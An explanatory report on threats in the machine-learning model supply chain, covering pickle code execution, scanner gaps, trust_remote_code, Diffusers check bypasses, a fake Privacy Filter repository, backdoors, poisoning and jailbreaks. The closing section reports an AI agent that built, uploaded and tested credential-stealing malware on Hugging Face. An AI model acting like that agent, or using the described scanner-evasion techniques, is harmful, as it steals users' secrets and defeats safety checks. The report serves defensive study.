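# Threats in the machine-learning model supply chain and how each is detected

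## How models are delivered and the two classes of threat

Most people and companies that use a machine-learning model did not train it themselves. Others collected the data, trained the model, packaged it into files, and published either the files or a service built on them. The model supply chain consists of the people and systems that produce, change, store or serve a model before it reaches its user. At each link, a careless or hostile party can alter what the user receives.

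A model can cause harm in two ways. Its files can run hostile code on the user's machine, or the files can be harmless as software but the model itself can behave badly. For example, it may comply with requests that it used to refuse, or write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. Defenders look for hostile code mainly by examining the files, and for bad behaviour mainly by testing the model. Large language models are vulnerable to both threats.

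### From training data to the user's machine

Apertus 1.5 is a convenient example of the supply chain because its makers documented almost every step. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. It is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its outputs. The smaller version has about 8 billion weights and the larger about 70 billion.

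The chain starts with data. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a first generation trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in more than 1,000 languages. The new version was trained further on text, images and audio, with roughly 4 trillion more tokens for the small model and 2 trillion for the large one. Data on this scale leaves room for data poisoning, in which someone plants examples in the training data to make the trained model misbehave. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) notes that scale can dilute a planted example but also makes a full manual audit infeasible. The Apertus team did publish the list of its datasets, but most producers of open-weight models release the weights without the data.

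Several rounds of further training then turned the raw model into an assistant. The team trained it on example conversations, on problems with checkable answers, and on pairs of responses in which a judge had preferred one. Only about 16,000 of the 3.7 million samples in the first round were refusals of harmful requests, so most of the model's safety behaviour had to come from later rounds. Even without an attacker, a round of training can damage what an earlier one built. The small model's score on a benchmark of retrieval from 128,000-token inputs fell from 61.5% to 18.9% after training on the example conversations. An extra round on long documents brought it back to 59.5%. Xu and colleagues could see the damage because they had measured the model at every stage.

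The team released the result on Hugging Face, the best-known model hub (a public site from which users download models). Users must first accept an acceptable-use policy, and this step also lets the team reach deployers with updates. After that, the team has little control over the model's behaviour. Anyone can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), and Xu and colleagues accept that this can remove refusals entirely. They therefore removed the refusals from their own release candidates and tested how useful those versions were for dangerous purposes.

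Other people then convert the files, often by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. An outside conversion on Hugging Face's *Apertus v1.5 8B -- FP8* page shrinks the small model from about 16 GiB to 11, and a coarser version takes up about 8. Another user unconnected with the Swiss team offers a text-only edition on Hugging Face's *apertus-v1.5-8b-text* page. This user removed the image and audio parts, cut down the vocabulary table, added 200 untrained rows for special tokens, rewrote the configuration and changed the marker at which programs stop generating. The page lists every change, as the licence requires. The uploader states that the main weights are exact copies and that the conversion checks did not include a full comparison of the model's numerical outputs with the original's.

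The chain can be longer. Ollama, a program for running models locally, has its own library of uploads, which includes a copy of the earlier Apertus 1.0. MichelRosselli explains in *apertus* that Unsloth, a maker of fine-tuning tools, quantized the official weights and published them in pieces. MichelRosselli then merged the pieces into a single file, wrote a simpler chat template and uploaded the result, warning that it may behave differently from the official release. A user who types one short command therefore receives a model that three parties have handled. All of them disclosed what they did, but a hostile uploader in the same position could hide their changes.

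### What a download contains

Most of a download is weights, and their file format is important for security. Safetensors files hold numbers and labels and leave no place for executable code. Pickle, Python's older format for saving objects, can run code when a program loads the file. *Loading models*, Hugging Face's documentation for its standard loading library, Transformers, calls pickle "known to be insecure". Transformers picks safetensors when a repository offers both formats. Chhabria's *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit* cites research from 2025 that still found pickle in roughly 45% of popular models on the hub.

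Several small files accompany the weights. The configuration records details such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. The tokenizer splits text into the tokens the model reads. Both are normally plain data, though Chhabria found a tokenizer that its author had saved as a pickle. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that a tampered tokenizer can also change how the model receives dangerous strings without running any code.

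The chat template is easier to overlook. It is a small program, written in a templating language, that turns a conversation into the single piece of text the model reads. In Hugging Face's *tiny-random/apertus*, a miniature test repository in the Apertus format, the template is 14 kilobytes and the configuration is 907 bytes. The template runs whenever the user sends a message, and anyone who edits it can add text to the model's input that the user never typed. GGUF, a single-file format popular for running models locally, contains the weights, the settings and the template, so a person who downloads "the weights" in that format also gets the template.

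Some repositories also include Python code, usually because the standard library does not yet support the model's design. This code runs with the user's full permissions. Transformers loads it only if the user sets the "trust_remote_code" option, and careful users also pin the download to one recorded version, since the repository's owner can change the code later. The text-only Apertus conversion was made partly so that people could load the model without custom code, because Transformers did not yet support the design of Apertus 1.5.

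### Models behind an API

Many users never download a model. They send text to a company's servers through an API, an interface that lets one program make requests to another, and get text back. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) announced such a service for Apertus 1.5 on the day of the model's release, with a chat site and a platform for developers.

Hosting a model moves the risk of hostile model files from the user to the host. However, the user can see almost nothing about how the model is run, including which weights are used, at what precision, and with what hidden instructions. The commercial host Featherless states on its *Apertus-v1.5-70B* page (2026) that it serves the model with quantized weights and a context limit of about 32,000 tokens, although the model can handle 262,144. A customer would find it hard to detect the quantization from the model's answers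 alone. A single service may also run on many people's hardware. LM Studio, whose software runs models locally, describes Public AI's chat service for Apertus 1.0 as using computers donated by partners around the world.

A host can also swap or alter the model without changing its name. If the host doesn't notify users, the change is called a silent update.

### The division into two classes

*LLM Supply Chain Security*, a guide from Promptfoo, a company that makes testing tools for AI applications, sorts every threat into one of two classes, bad files or bad behaviour, and pairs each class with a detection method.

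A code-execution threat is a model file, or an accompanying file, that runs an attacker's code on the user's machine. Promptfoo's examples include pickle files with hostile instructions, programs hidden inside model files, and code that steals passwords when the model loads. The detection method for this class is static analysis, which examines a file without running it. It is relevant to organisations that host open-weight models themselves.

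A behavioural threat is harm that comes from what the model outputs or does. Promptfoo lists silent updates, poisoned training data and alignment degradation, which is the loss of trained safety behaviour after a later change such as fine-tuning. The matching detection method is to test the model against a baseline, a record of how a reference model behaved. In the guide's example, a developer runs a set of hostile prompts, saves the results, then repeats the run daily and raises an alarm if the failure rate has risen by more than 5%. Behavioural threats apply to everyone who uses a language model, hosted or not.

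Promptfoo's guide separates the two classes of threat because nobody can hash behaviour. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and for ordinary software a matching hash is good evidence that the program will do what it did before. The argument is sound, but the guide overstates it by claiming that a model file stays identical under behavioural attack. Fine-tuning and poisoned training both change the weights. Comparing the file's hash with an earlier one would reveal the change, but finding out whether it made the model worse would require a test.

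The scheme also matches what Promptfoo sells. Its file scanner, ModelAudit, is free, with a hosted version on its paid platform. For behavioural testing, large customers pay a subscription and buy extra test requests beyond a monthly allowance, according to the company-research site Sacra. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was acquiring Promptfoo, which now describes itself as part of OpenAI, a major host of models. These commercial interests are a reason to test the scheme on real incidents before relying on it, though they don't make it wrong. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang instead sort threats by the stage at which the attacker gets in, from data collection to maintenance. They consider "poisoning" too broad a word because a poisoned training set and a poisoned document store need different defences.

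### Kinds of check, and how they fail

Two methods are too few to describe what defenders actually do. The table separates five, by the access that each one needs.

| Check | What it involves | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Examining a file without running it | The files |
| Dynamic analysis | Loading or running the files in isolation and recording what the process does to the system | The files and a sandbox (an isolated environment) |
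| Provenance check | Verifying by hash or digital signature that a file is the one a named publisher released | The files and a trusted reference |
| Behavioural test | Sending prompts and judging or measuring the outputs | Queries |
| Inspection of weights and activations | Analysing the learned numbers, or the intermediate values that the model computes for an input | The weights |

Promptfoo uses "dynamic analysis" for what the table calls a behavioural test. Separate terms are useful because running a model file in a sandbox can show that it opened a network connection without showing anything about the quality of the model's answers. The choice of method often depends on access. Customers of a hosted service can only query the model, so the behavioural test is the only one of the five methods they can use.

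Every check makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless item that the check flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it passes. When harmful items are rare, even a low false-positive rate, the share of harmless items wrongly flagged, can produce far more false alarms than real detections. Chhabria reports that Hugging Face has over two million models and that the security company JFrog once found about 100 with hostile code in them. If those were the only malicious models, a scanner that caught all of them but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 20,000 false alarms, and only about one flagged model in 200 would be malicious.

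Chhabria, who works on ModelAudit, reports zero false positives in a final run on 100 models. That is encouraging, but a scanner with a true false-positive rate of 3% would still raise no false alarms on 100 harmless models about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). The run also followed several rounds of correcting the scanner against real models from the hub, so it is weaker evidence than a test on models chosen by an outsider.

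When scanners disagree, it can be hard to tell whether one raised a false positive or the others missed a threat. Chhabria describes a Tagalog language model whose weight file ModelAudit rated critical, while three other scanners found no issue and a fourth rated it suspicious. He counts this as a miss by the three. But ModelAudit found a loading pattern that attackers also use, and he does not report that the file did anything hostile, so ModelAudit's result could equally be a false positive.

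Scanners can produce false negatives, so a clean result does not prove that a file is safe. In another of Chhabria's examples, a file in a format for mobile devices contained operations that could write to disk and run Python. Three scanners reported no issue and two more could not read the format, so a user who saw no warnings might have assumed the file was safe.

Behavioural tests have the same limit, because they cover only the prompts the tester thought to send. When Xu and colleagues sent plainly worded harmful requests to the small Apertus model, 1.3% of the attempts succeeded. With jailbreaks, prompts that people had written to get around refusals, 31.5% did. Someone who ran only the first test would have called the model close to safe. A backdoor is even harder to catch this way, because it is hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain input, the trigger, is present, and a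 backdoored model can score normally on every standard benchmark.

The backdoor also fits poorly into the two-class scheme, which assigns behavioural threats to behavioural tests. Chat templates fit poorly for a different reason, because the harm appears in the model's behaviour but the cause is in a readable text file. A copy uploaded under a trusted name might pass both a file scan and a round of prompts, and then only a provenance check would reveal that it came from somebody else. If the scheme holds, the method it pairs with each threat should be the one that finds it, which can be tested against real incidents.

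## Malicious pickle files on Hugging Face, and static scanning

In January 2025 the software-security company ReversingLabs reported two models to Hugging Face because their files contained a reverse shell, which makes the victim's computer connect to the attacker's and run the commands it receives. Hugging Face scans every upload, but its scanners had not marked either model as unsafe. Hugging Face removed both within a day, and ReversingLabs published the case in February under the name nullifAI.

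The uploads looked like a trial run. Neither imitated a popular model, and the uploader had compressed the files in a format that PyTorch, the machine-learning library whose file type they used, does not open by default. A victim would probably have had to unpack them first. The malicious code was at the start of each pickle, so anyone who unpacked and disassembled the file could easily find it.

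### Why loading a pickle runs code

Unlike most file formats, which describe data, a pickle contains instructions for rebuilding data. Python follows them with a small built-in interpreter called the Pickle Machine. As *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes, the interpreter keeps a stack, a pile of values that each instruction adds to or takes from. Many of the 68 kinds of instruction are routine, such as putting a number on the stack, starting a list or adding an item to the list.

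A model contains numbers and lists, but also objects that a library such as PyTorch defines. Python saves such an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. One instruction names a function, which the interpreter imports and puts on the stack. Further instructions add the function's arguments, such as the shape of a table of weights. A call instruction then runs the function and replaces it and its arguments on the stack with the result. At the stop instruction, the interpreter returns whatever is on top of the stack to the user's program as the finished model.

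The programmer who defines a class of objects chooses its rebuilding function, which can be nearly any function that Python can import. An attacker can therefore choose one that runs operating-system commands and supply a command as its argument. The format is designed to allow this, and the interpreter makes the same kind of call for a harmless model, with a different function and arguments. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) count six instructions in *SafePickle* that can lead to hostile code running. Some only import a module or create an object, but Python may run code then too.

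The malicious call runs when the file is loaded, even if the victim never prompts the model. The pickle interpreter executes each instruction as it reads it, without first checking that the rest of the file is valid. If the file is broken partway through, the user sees an error, but every call before the break has already run.

### Reading the instructions without running them

A static scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without executing them. Picklescan, an open-source tool that Hugging Face uses, extracts the names of the functions a pickle imports and compares them with a list of dangerous ones. Other tools translate the instructions into something close to ordinary Python, so an analyst can see the functions' arguments as well as their names.

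*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) presents MalHug, a scanner that makes this translation and then follows the data through the recovered code. A program might have good reason to read the computer's settings or to contact a server, but code that sends those settings to an unknown server looks like theft. MalHug also searches for known patterns of hostile commands, which a list of Python functions would not contain.

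Picklescan missed the nullifAI models partly because it checked that a file was valid before it looked for dangerous functions. The instructions in both models failed with an error shortly after the reverse shell. ReversingLabs tested this with a harmless pickle that wrote a short text file when loaded. Picklescan gave a warning for the intact version. After the researchers inserted one faulty byte near the end, Picklescan reported an error but no dangerous function, and loading the broken pickle still wrote the text file. ReversingLabs thinks the unusual compression also helped the models get past the scanner.

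Hugging Face then changed Picklescan so that it finds threats in broken files, and the change seems to have worked. Ohayon and colleagues later ran Picklescan on five real malicious files, and it caught four. Those were probably the four files from the nullifAI case, since the team had chosen the fifth because Hugging Face's scanners missed it.

ReversingLabs found the models with its own static scanner, Spectra Assure. The scanner's rules look for saved data that can run code, start processes or open network connections, and the models triggered all three. Static scanning could therefore detect this threat in 2025, but the scanner Hugging Face relied on had a gap.

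### Forbidden calls, permitted calls and learned patterns

Picklescan's list of forbidden calls, or denylist, can never be complete because Python and its libraries contain far more functions than anyone can review. An attacker needs only one dangerous function that the list omits. ReversingLabs mentions that researchers at Checkmarx, another security company, had already found some such functions.

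An allowlist blocks every call that its makers have not approved. PyTorch's "weights-only" loader, the default since version 2.6 in January 2025, uses one. It checks calls as the file loads, so it does not have to scan the whole file in advance. It permits a small set of functions for rebuilding tables of numbers and stops at anything else. Such a loader should have stopped the nullifAI code at its first forbidden import, whatever came later in the file. But it also blocks harmless models that call functions outside the set.

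Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall to keep the strictness of an allowlist and refuse fewer harmless models. It produces a separate policy for each library:

1. PickleBall starts from the library's source code and the class of model that the user expects to load.
2. If the class has its own rebuilding function, that function goes on a list of permitted calls. Otherwise the class goes on a list of permitted imports.
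3. PickleBall does the same for the types of object that the model can contain, until it finds no new ones.
4. When a user loads a model, PickleBall enforces the two lists. A forbidden import yields an empty stand-in object, which raises an alarm only if something tries to use it.

The stand-ins help because some model files contain data left over from training, such as optimizer details, that isn't needed to run the model. A strict loader would reject the whole file because of this data.

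Ohayon and colleagues considered a policy for every library too cumbersome, so they trained a classifier instead. Their tool, SafePickle, measures each kind of instruction as a share of all the instructions in a file. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then learns which mixtures are typical of malicious files. SafePickle ignores function names, so it needs no list of them.

The first three rows of the table come from Kellas and colleagues, and the last two from Ohayon and colleagues.

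| Method | Test files | Malicious files caught | Harmless files blocked or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls (ModelScan) | 84 malicious, 252 harmless | 89% | 6% |
| Permitted calls (PyTorch's weights-only loader) | The same | 100% | 38% |
| Policy per library (PickleBall) | The same | 100% | 20% |
| Trained classifier (SafePickle) | Part of its own collection of 79 malicious and 648 harmless | 87.5% | 3% |
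| Trained classifier (SafePickle) | PickleBall's collection, counted as 82 malicious and 255 harmless | 93% | 39% |

ModelScan, a free scanner from the security company Protect AI, missed nine files. Five used functions that were not on its list, and three fetched further malicious content only at runtime, which static scanning does not cover. The ninth had no effect without another malicious file. A tool that instead loads each model and monitors its system calls caught only 44 of the 84.

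Both allowlist methods stopped every malicious file, which is plausible because hostile code usually needs functions that no model needs. But the test included only 84 malicious files, and Kellas and colleagues took 82 of them from earlier research that had used scanners to find malicious models, so attacks that those scanners could not detect are missing from the sample. PickleBall's policies also permit more calls than models use. For flair, a library for text analysis, the policy permits 62 calls, while the models made six. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted calls into something harmful, though they knew of no such attack.

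The weights-only loader's 38% refusal rate overstates how often it would block an ordinary user. All 95 blocked models came from four of the 16 libraries in the test, and more than half belonged to one family of image-recognition models, YOLOv11. In a separate survey of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, Kellas and colleagues found that 15% contained a model the loader would refuse. That is still a serious inconvenience, because people downloaded those repositories almost 80 million times in a month. Library authors have responded by turning the protection off. Flair, for example, disables it in its own loading function, so its users must rely on scanners or read the file themselves.

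PickleBall loaded 17 of the 18 flair models, but only 15 of the 51 YOLOv11 models. Most of its refusals occurred because the YOLO files refer to the same component by different names, and the policy recognised only one of them. The researchers also had to edit some libraries by hand before their program could analyse them. Generating a policy took a median of 14 seconds, and loading a model under it took about 2% longer than usual.

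SafePickle's false-positive rate was 3% on files from its own collection but 39% on files collected for PickleBall, which suggests that the classifier had partly learned what harmless files looked like in its own collection. The first test was also small. The published percentages fit a test set of 16 malicious files, of which SafePickle caught 14.

The paper's headline comparison also needs correcting. It reports an F1 score, which combines missed threats and false alarms, of 90% for SafePickle and at most 63% for existing scanners. The published rates imply that SafePickle's score is an average over malicious and harmless files, while the scanners' scores count only malicious files. Calculated the same way as the scanners' scores, SafePickle's would be about 82%, which is still higher.

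The two groups also report different results for ModelScan. Kellas and colleagues found that it flagged 6% of harmless files, while Ohayon and colleagues report 100% on nearly the same collection. Ohayon and colleagues counted any issue the tool raised as a detection, and they may have used a different version. In their tests, Picklescan flagged every harmless file in their own collection but only 7% of those in PickleBall's. A scanner's accuracy figure therefore means little unless the files and settings used are also reported.

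### Gaps that later studies found

The nullifAI files were pickles that a scanner failed to read properly. Later researchers found other forms of the same weakness. Ohayon and colleagues rebuilt nine evasive files from the Hide and Seek study, most of which wrapped a malicious pickle in compression or an archive. Existing scanners did well almost only on plain pickles, while SafePickle's random forest detected all nine files. Its advantage probably comes from unpacking the files, since a classifier can't detect malicious instructions that aren't in its input.

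Other gaps concern formats that do not use pickle. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined two formats that their makers presented as safer: the current format of the deep-learning library Keras, and Skops, a format for models from the scikit-learn library. Both describe the model in JSON, a plain text format for data, but the loading program turns that description back into Python objects and function calls. The researchers found six ways to make the program run code of their choosing. The developers have since fixed them.

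With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded working examples several weeks after the flaws had become public. Hugging Face ran four scanners on each file and displayed the most severe verdict. It labeled two malicious Skops files "Safe". None of the scanners supported the format, but two reported "No issue" instead of reporting that it was unsupported. Picklescan missed a malicious pickle because of its file name, although two other scanners detected it. Hugging Face also labeled harmless Keras models "Unsafe" only because they contained a Lambda layer, a component that can hold custom Python code.

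A wrong "Safe" label may be worse than no label because it reassures users. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had shared or loaded models, and 39 said that built-in scanners on a hub would make them more comfortable loading a model. This result is unsurprising, though the sample was small and not random.

### Ninety-one malicious models, or 51,700 unsafe ones

Published counts of dangerous models on Hugging Face differ by a factor of more than 500. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues ran MalHug for three months on a copy of the hub at Ant Group, a Chinese financial-technology company, and found 91 malicious models among 705,991, or about one in 7,800. Protect AI began scanning the hub in October 2024, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. By April 2025 it had found 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, according to a Hugging Face report cited by Digregorio and colleagues.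 That is about one in 27 of the 1.41 million repositories Protect AI had scanned.

The larger number is a count of issues, and flagged models had about seven each on average. Protect AI also scanned the hub later, when it was bigger, and looked for more kinds of problem. But most of the gap between 91 and 51,700 models exists because MalHug's count includes only models with code that the researchers judged to be malicious, while Protect AI's includes models with features that an attacker could use. For example, an older Protect AI count included any model that used functions that can execute arbitrary code, which was 3,354 of more than 400,000 models.

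MalHug's first stage searched for risky functions, much as Picklescan does, and found about 3,960 uses of them in models. Closer analysis and manual review then reduced these to the 91 malicious models. Of the risky uses, 3,775 were calls to "getattr", a Python function that fetches a part of an object by name. Attackers can use it to reach a dangerous function indirectly, but ordinary programs also use it often. Zhao and colleagues examined what the models passed to getattr and found no malicious cases.

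The ability to run code is weak evidence of an attack. Hugging Face's Transformers library writes getattr into a file of training settings that accompanies many fine-tuned models. One flair model for finding names in English text, with more than a million downloads, triggers a warning on its Hugging Face page. Kellas and colleagues had to check the model's instructions against the flair library's source code to confirm it was harmless. Few users would do that for every download, and people who see many warnings like this are likely to start ignoring them.

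False alarms could account for nearly all of the larger count of 51,700. Protect AI flagged 3.7% of repositories, and in Kellas and colleagues' test its free scanner flagged 6% of harmless pickle models. The samples and products differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

Deciding whether a model is malicious takes judgement. Some of MalHug's 91 models were demonstrations by security researchers that did no direct harm. Others were harder to classify. One account uploaded ten models with reverse shells and labelled them "for research use", but they connected to real servers in Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. One of these models was named "baller10", which resembles the name of a nullifAI repository, "ballr7", but nobody has shown that the same person made both.

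MalHug's figure is a minimum, because there was no complete list of malicious models to show how many it missed. The figure is also two years old. Still, it is close to the roughly 100 models JFrog had found, and it is a better estimate of actual attacks than a count of models that can run code.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face introduced safetensors in September 2022 to avoid having to judge whether a file's instructions are safe. The format has no place for code, so the loading program needs very few operations and does not need to import or call functions named in the file. A safetensors file would have no place for a payload like the one in the nullifAI models, so scanners would not have to recognise it. Outside experts have audited the format.

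Adoption of safetensors has been slower than its advantages might suggest. Kellas and colleagues, who estimated pickle's share of popular models at 45%, surveyed repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025 and found that 21% offered only pickle. Many repositories keep an old pickle copy beside the safetensors file. Recent language models are usually first released in safetensors, but people who fine-tune them often add a pickle containing their training settings. Kellas and colleagues found such files beside models derived from Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1.

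Safetensors also leaves out the model's architecture, the code that defines how to combine the weights. For common architectures, users can get this code from an established library, but for others it may come from the same stranger who uploaded the weights. Digregorio and colleagues argue that such formats shift the trust problem to the code. The same is true of GGUF to a lesser extent, since a GGUF file has no pickle instructions but does include a chat template.

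A safe file format also doesn't guarantee that the weights are safe. Someone who trains a backdoor into a model can save it as safetensors, and the file will load without running any hostile code.

### Flagged models in use

A warning on a model's page helps only if the model's users see it and act on it. In October 2026, Nguyen, Le and Babar reported in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* how often developers use models with such warnings. They started from 16,977 models in Protect AI's public database, far fewer than 51,700, perhaps because the database uses narrower criteria or because some models have disappeared. They then searched for the models' names in public code on GitHub.

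Of the flagged models, 3,757 (22%) appeared in the code of 5,040 projects. Flagged models also appeared in 1,239 applications hosted on Hugging Face, and people had fine-tuned some of them into 419 further models. The most frequently mentioned was a miniature model that Hugging Face uses for automated tests, which is probably of little concern. The second was a classifier that judges whether a text is positive or negative, with over 655,000 downloads and mentions in 449 projects. Of the 24 models fine-tuned from it, only four had moved to safetensors.

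These numbers measure exposure and do not show that anyone was attacked. The flags come from scanners, which raise false alarms, and a program that names a model may never load it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore looked more closely at code involving 289 of the models and found 533 places where a program loads a model with a pickle-type flag without effective protection. The loading function offered no safeguard in 272 of them, and the developer had omitted or switched off an available one in the other 261.

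Some of the 261 programs are probably safe. A developer who omits PyTorch's weights-only setting still gets the protection in version 2.6 or later, and Transformers uses safetensors by default where a repository offers it. How many of the programs are exposed depends on the versions their users have installed. However, Nguyen and colleagues found no recurring pattern of use in which code checked a model's hash or origin before loading it.

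In 48 places the developer had also set "trust_remote_code" to true. This option allows code to run from Python files that are separate from the weights, so even a perfect pickle scanner would not examine them.

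## The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter, and code outside the weight file

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds personal information in text and removes it. By 7 May a copy from an account called Open-OSS was first on Hugging Face's list of trending models. Its page repeated OpenAI's description almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's documentation, but it told users to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords. The security company HiddenLayer found the copy and describes the attack in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

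The copy had received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks somebody inflated both numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two formats that look machine-generated, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. The evidence that the downloads were inflated is less direct, and even an accurate download count would not show how many people ran the script.

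The script, loader.py, first printed fake training output to look like a real loading program. A function whose name suggested a file-integrity check then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and passed it to PowerShell, a Windows command tool, in a hidden window. The command downloaded another script, which asked for administrator rights, set Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore the next file, and ran that file. That program copied saved passwords, browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and remote-login keys, and took screenshots. On Linux and macOS, the PowerShell step failed without an error message.

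None of this code was in the weights, so a scan of the weight file alone would have missed it. A static scanner that read loader.py could have found several suspicious features, including a disguised web address and the hidden PowerShell window. It could not have examined the password stealer, which was on another server. The attacker could also change the command on the text-sharing site at any time without changing the hashes of the repository's files. Checking the publisher's name would have been the simplest way to spot the copy.

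Some of the accounts that liked the fake also followed an account called anthfu, which had uploaded six repositories named after other models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 24 April. Their loader had a different hash from the one in the fake Privacy Filter, so a search for exact copies would not have connected them, but both loaders fetched their commands from the same address.

HiddenLayer also found that one of the attack's servers had distributed a program linked to an earlier attack on npm, the main site for JavaScript packages. The Hacker News (2026) connects the malware in that earlier attack to Silver Fox, a Chinese hacking group. A shared server is weak evidence of who was responsible, and HiddenLayer calls the campaigns only "possibly linked".

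### Custom model code and trust_remote_code

Victims of the fake Privacy Filter ran the script themselves. The custom code in some model repositories runs automatically when Transformers loads the model, if the user has set trust_remote_code to true.

The "auto_map" entry in a model's configuration lists the Python files that define the model. If `trust_remote_code` is on, Transformers downloads and imports those files. Importing a Python file runs it, so hostile code can act before the library reads any weights. A user who turns the setting on approves all of the repository's model code, including parts they have never read.

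*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found more than 45,000 repositories with custom code across five model hubs. On Hugging Face, such repositories made up 1.7% of about 2.1 million. These figures may be overestimates, because the study counted any repository that contained certain file names, including one that is common in ordinary Python projects.

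Custom code is far more common among leading language models. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* that nearly half of the top 60 text-generation models on Hugging Face required it. A rule against running custom code would therefore exclude many of the models people most want to use.

Siddiq and colleagues also tested whether static analysis could find dangerous code. They traced which of the 128,487 Python files could run while a model loads, then ran four general-purpose tools on the 67,009 that could. The table gives the results for Hugging Face.

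| Tool | Repositories flagged | Most common finding |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 7.7% | "Assert" statements, which stop a program if a condition is false (78% of findings) |
| Semgrep | 4.6% | Use of the NumPy library in PyTorch code (42%) |
| CodeQL | 5.2% | Comparisons that might reveal a secret through their timing (98%) |
| YARA | 7.0% | A file format for 3D graphics (83%) |

Most of these findings have little to do with attacks. Bandit's 10,097 warnings about hard-coded passwords may be mostly false alarms, since code for language models has many variables with "token" in their names. Semgrep's results are more relevant because they include 494 uses of "eval", a function that runs text as code, though legitimate programs also use it. Siddiq and colleagues regard the YARA matches as signs of particular file types and environments rather than clear evidence of malware.

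The researchers also tried ClamAV, Picklescan, ModelScan and ModelAudit, four scanners used on model uploads. None reported a problem in the code that could run during loading. These tools mainly examine saved model files, so the result is weak evidence that the code was safe.

When Siddiq and colleagues compared five model hubs in October 2025, only Hugging Face scanned uploads automatically. At OpenMMLab, a small collection of computer-vision models, maintainers reviewed each contribution. No hub isolated custom code from the rest of the user's machine, so users had to decide whether to trust it. In about 600 online discussions, the researchers found developers who wrongly thought trust_remote_code only let the library read extra information about the model, and others who confused it with pinning a version.

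### The Diffusers flaws

A user who leaves trust_remote_code off expects no code from the repository to run. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) showed that until May 2026, a malicious repository could run code despite this setting in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. Users install the library about 200,000 times a day. Zafran, the security company where Zaban and Shani work, published the findings in July.

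Diffusers downloaded a model in two steps. It first fetched the configuration and checked whether the model needed custom code that the user had not allowed. If the check found none, Diffusers made a second request for the rest of the files and loaded them without checking again. An attacker therefore only needed code that the library would load but the check would miss.

One way was to change the configuration between the two requests. Zafran measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. Targeting a particular user would be difficult, but the owner of a popular repository could repeatedly switch to a malicious configuration for a moment and then back. With 100,000 first-time downloads spread evenly over a day, each switch would catch an average of 0.35 users (100,000 / 86,400 × 0.3), or about one for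 every three attempts. The attack worked only if the user's machine did not already have a copy of the model.

Another flaw did not depend on timing. When a user did not name a custom pipeline (a script that runs the parts of a model in order), Python recorded the value as "None". Diffusers turned this into the file name "None.py" and looked for that file in the repository. The check used a different part of the program and did not detect the file, so an attacker could upload hostile code under that name and Diffusers would run it.

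The check also did not run when a user loaded a model without calling the download function, for example from a folder already on disk. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) explains that the check was inside that function.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May, by checking permission at the step that loads the code. The check therefore applies however the code arrived. Programs that use an older version remain exposed. Pinning a download to one recorded version should prevent the timing attack, because both requests would return the same files, but it would not help if that version already contained a None.py. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in Transformers, which Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged.

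### A repository without weights

On 24 November 2026 a new Hugging Face account published what appeared to be a fine-tuned Llama model. Its files contained code to steal passwords and keys from any computer that loaded the model. JFrog analysed the attack and concluded with high confidence that an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) had built, uploaded and tested it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's report.

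Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malicious code ran on the machine that had made it and posted that machine's secrets to Hugging Face. The secrets included an API key, a database password and a list of tasks, and showed that the agent was a system called ARTEX running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. This is good evidence that the code ran inside an agent's task, but weaker evidence of how much the agent did without help. JFrog has not identified the person who directed the agent.

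The fake Llama model had three ways to run hostile code. Its configuration pointed to malicious Python files, one of them named "modeling_evil.py", two of its weight files were malicious pickles, and its chat template contained code meant to run commands. Current versions of PyTorch and Transformers block the pickles and the template by default, but the Python files would run for anyone who set trust_remote_code to true.

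Five hours later the same account published "mistral-7b-utterance", which contained no weights, so a pickle scanner had no file to examine. Hugging Face showed no warning on it. The hostile code did not need weights because it ran before the library would have looked for them. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

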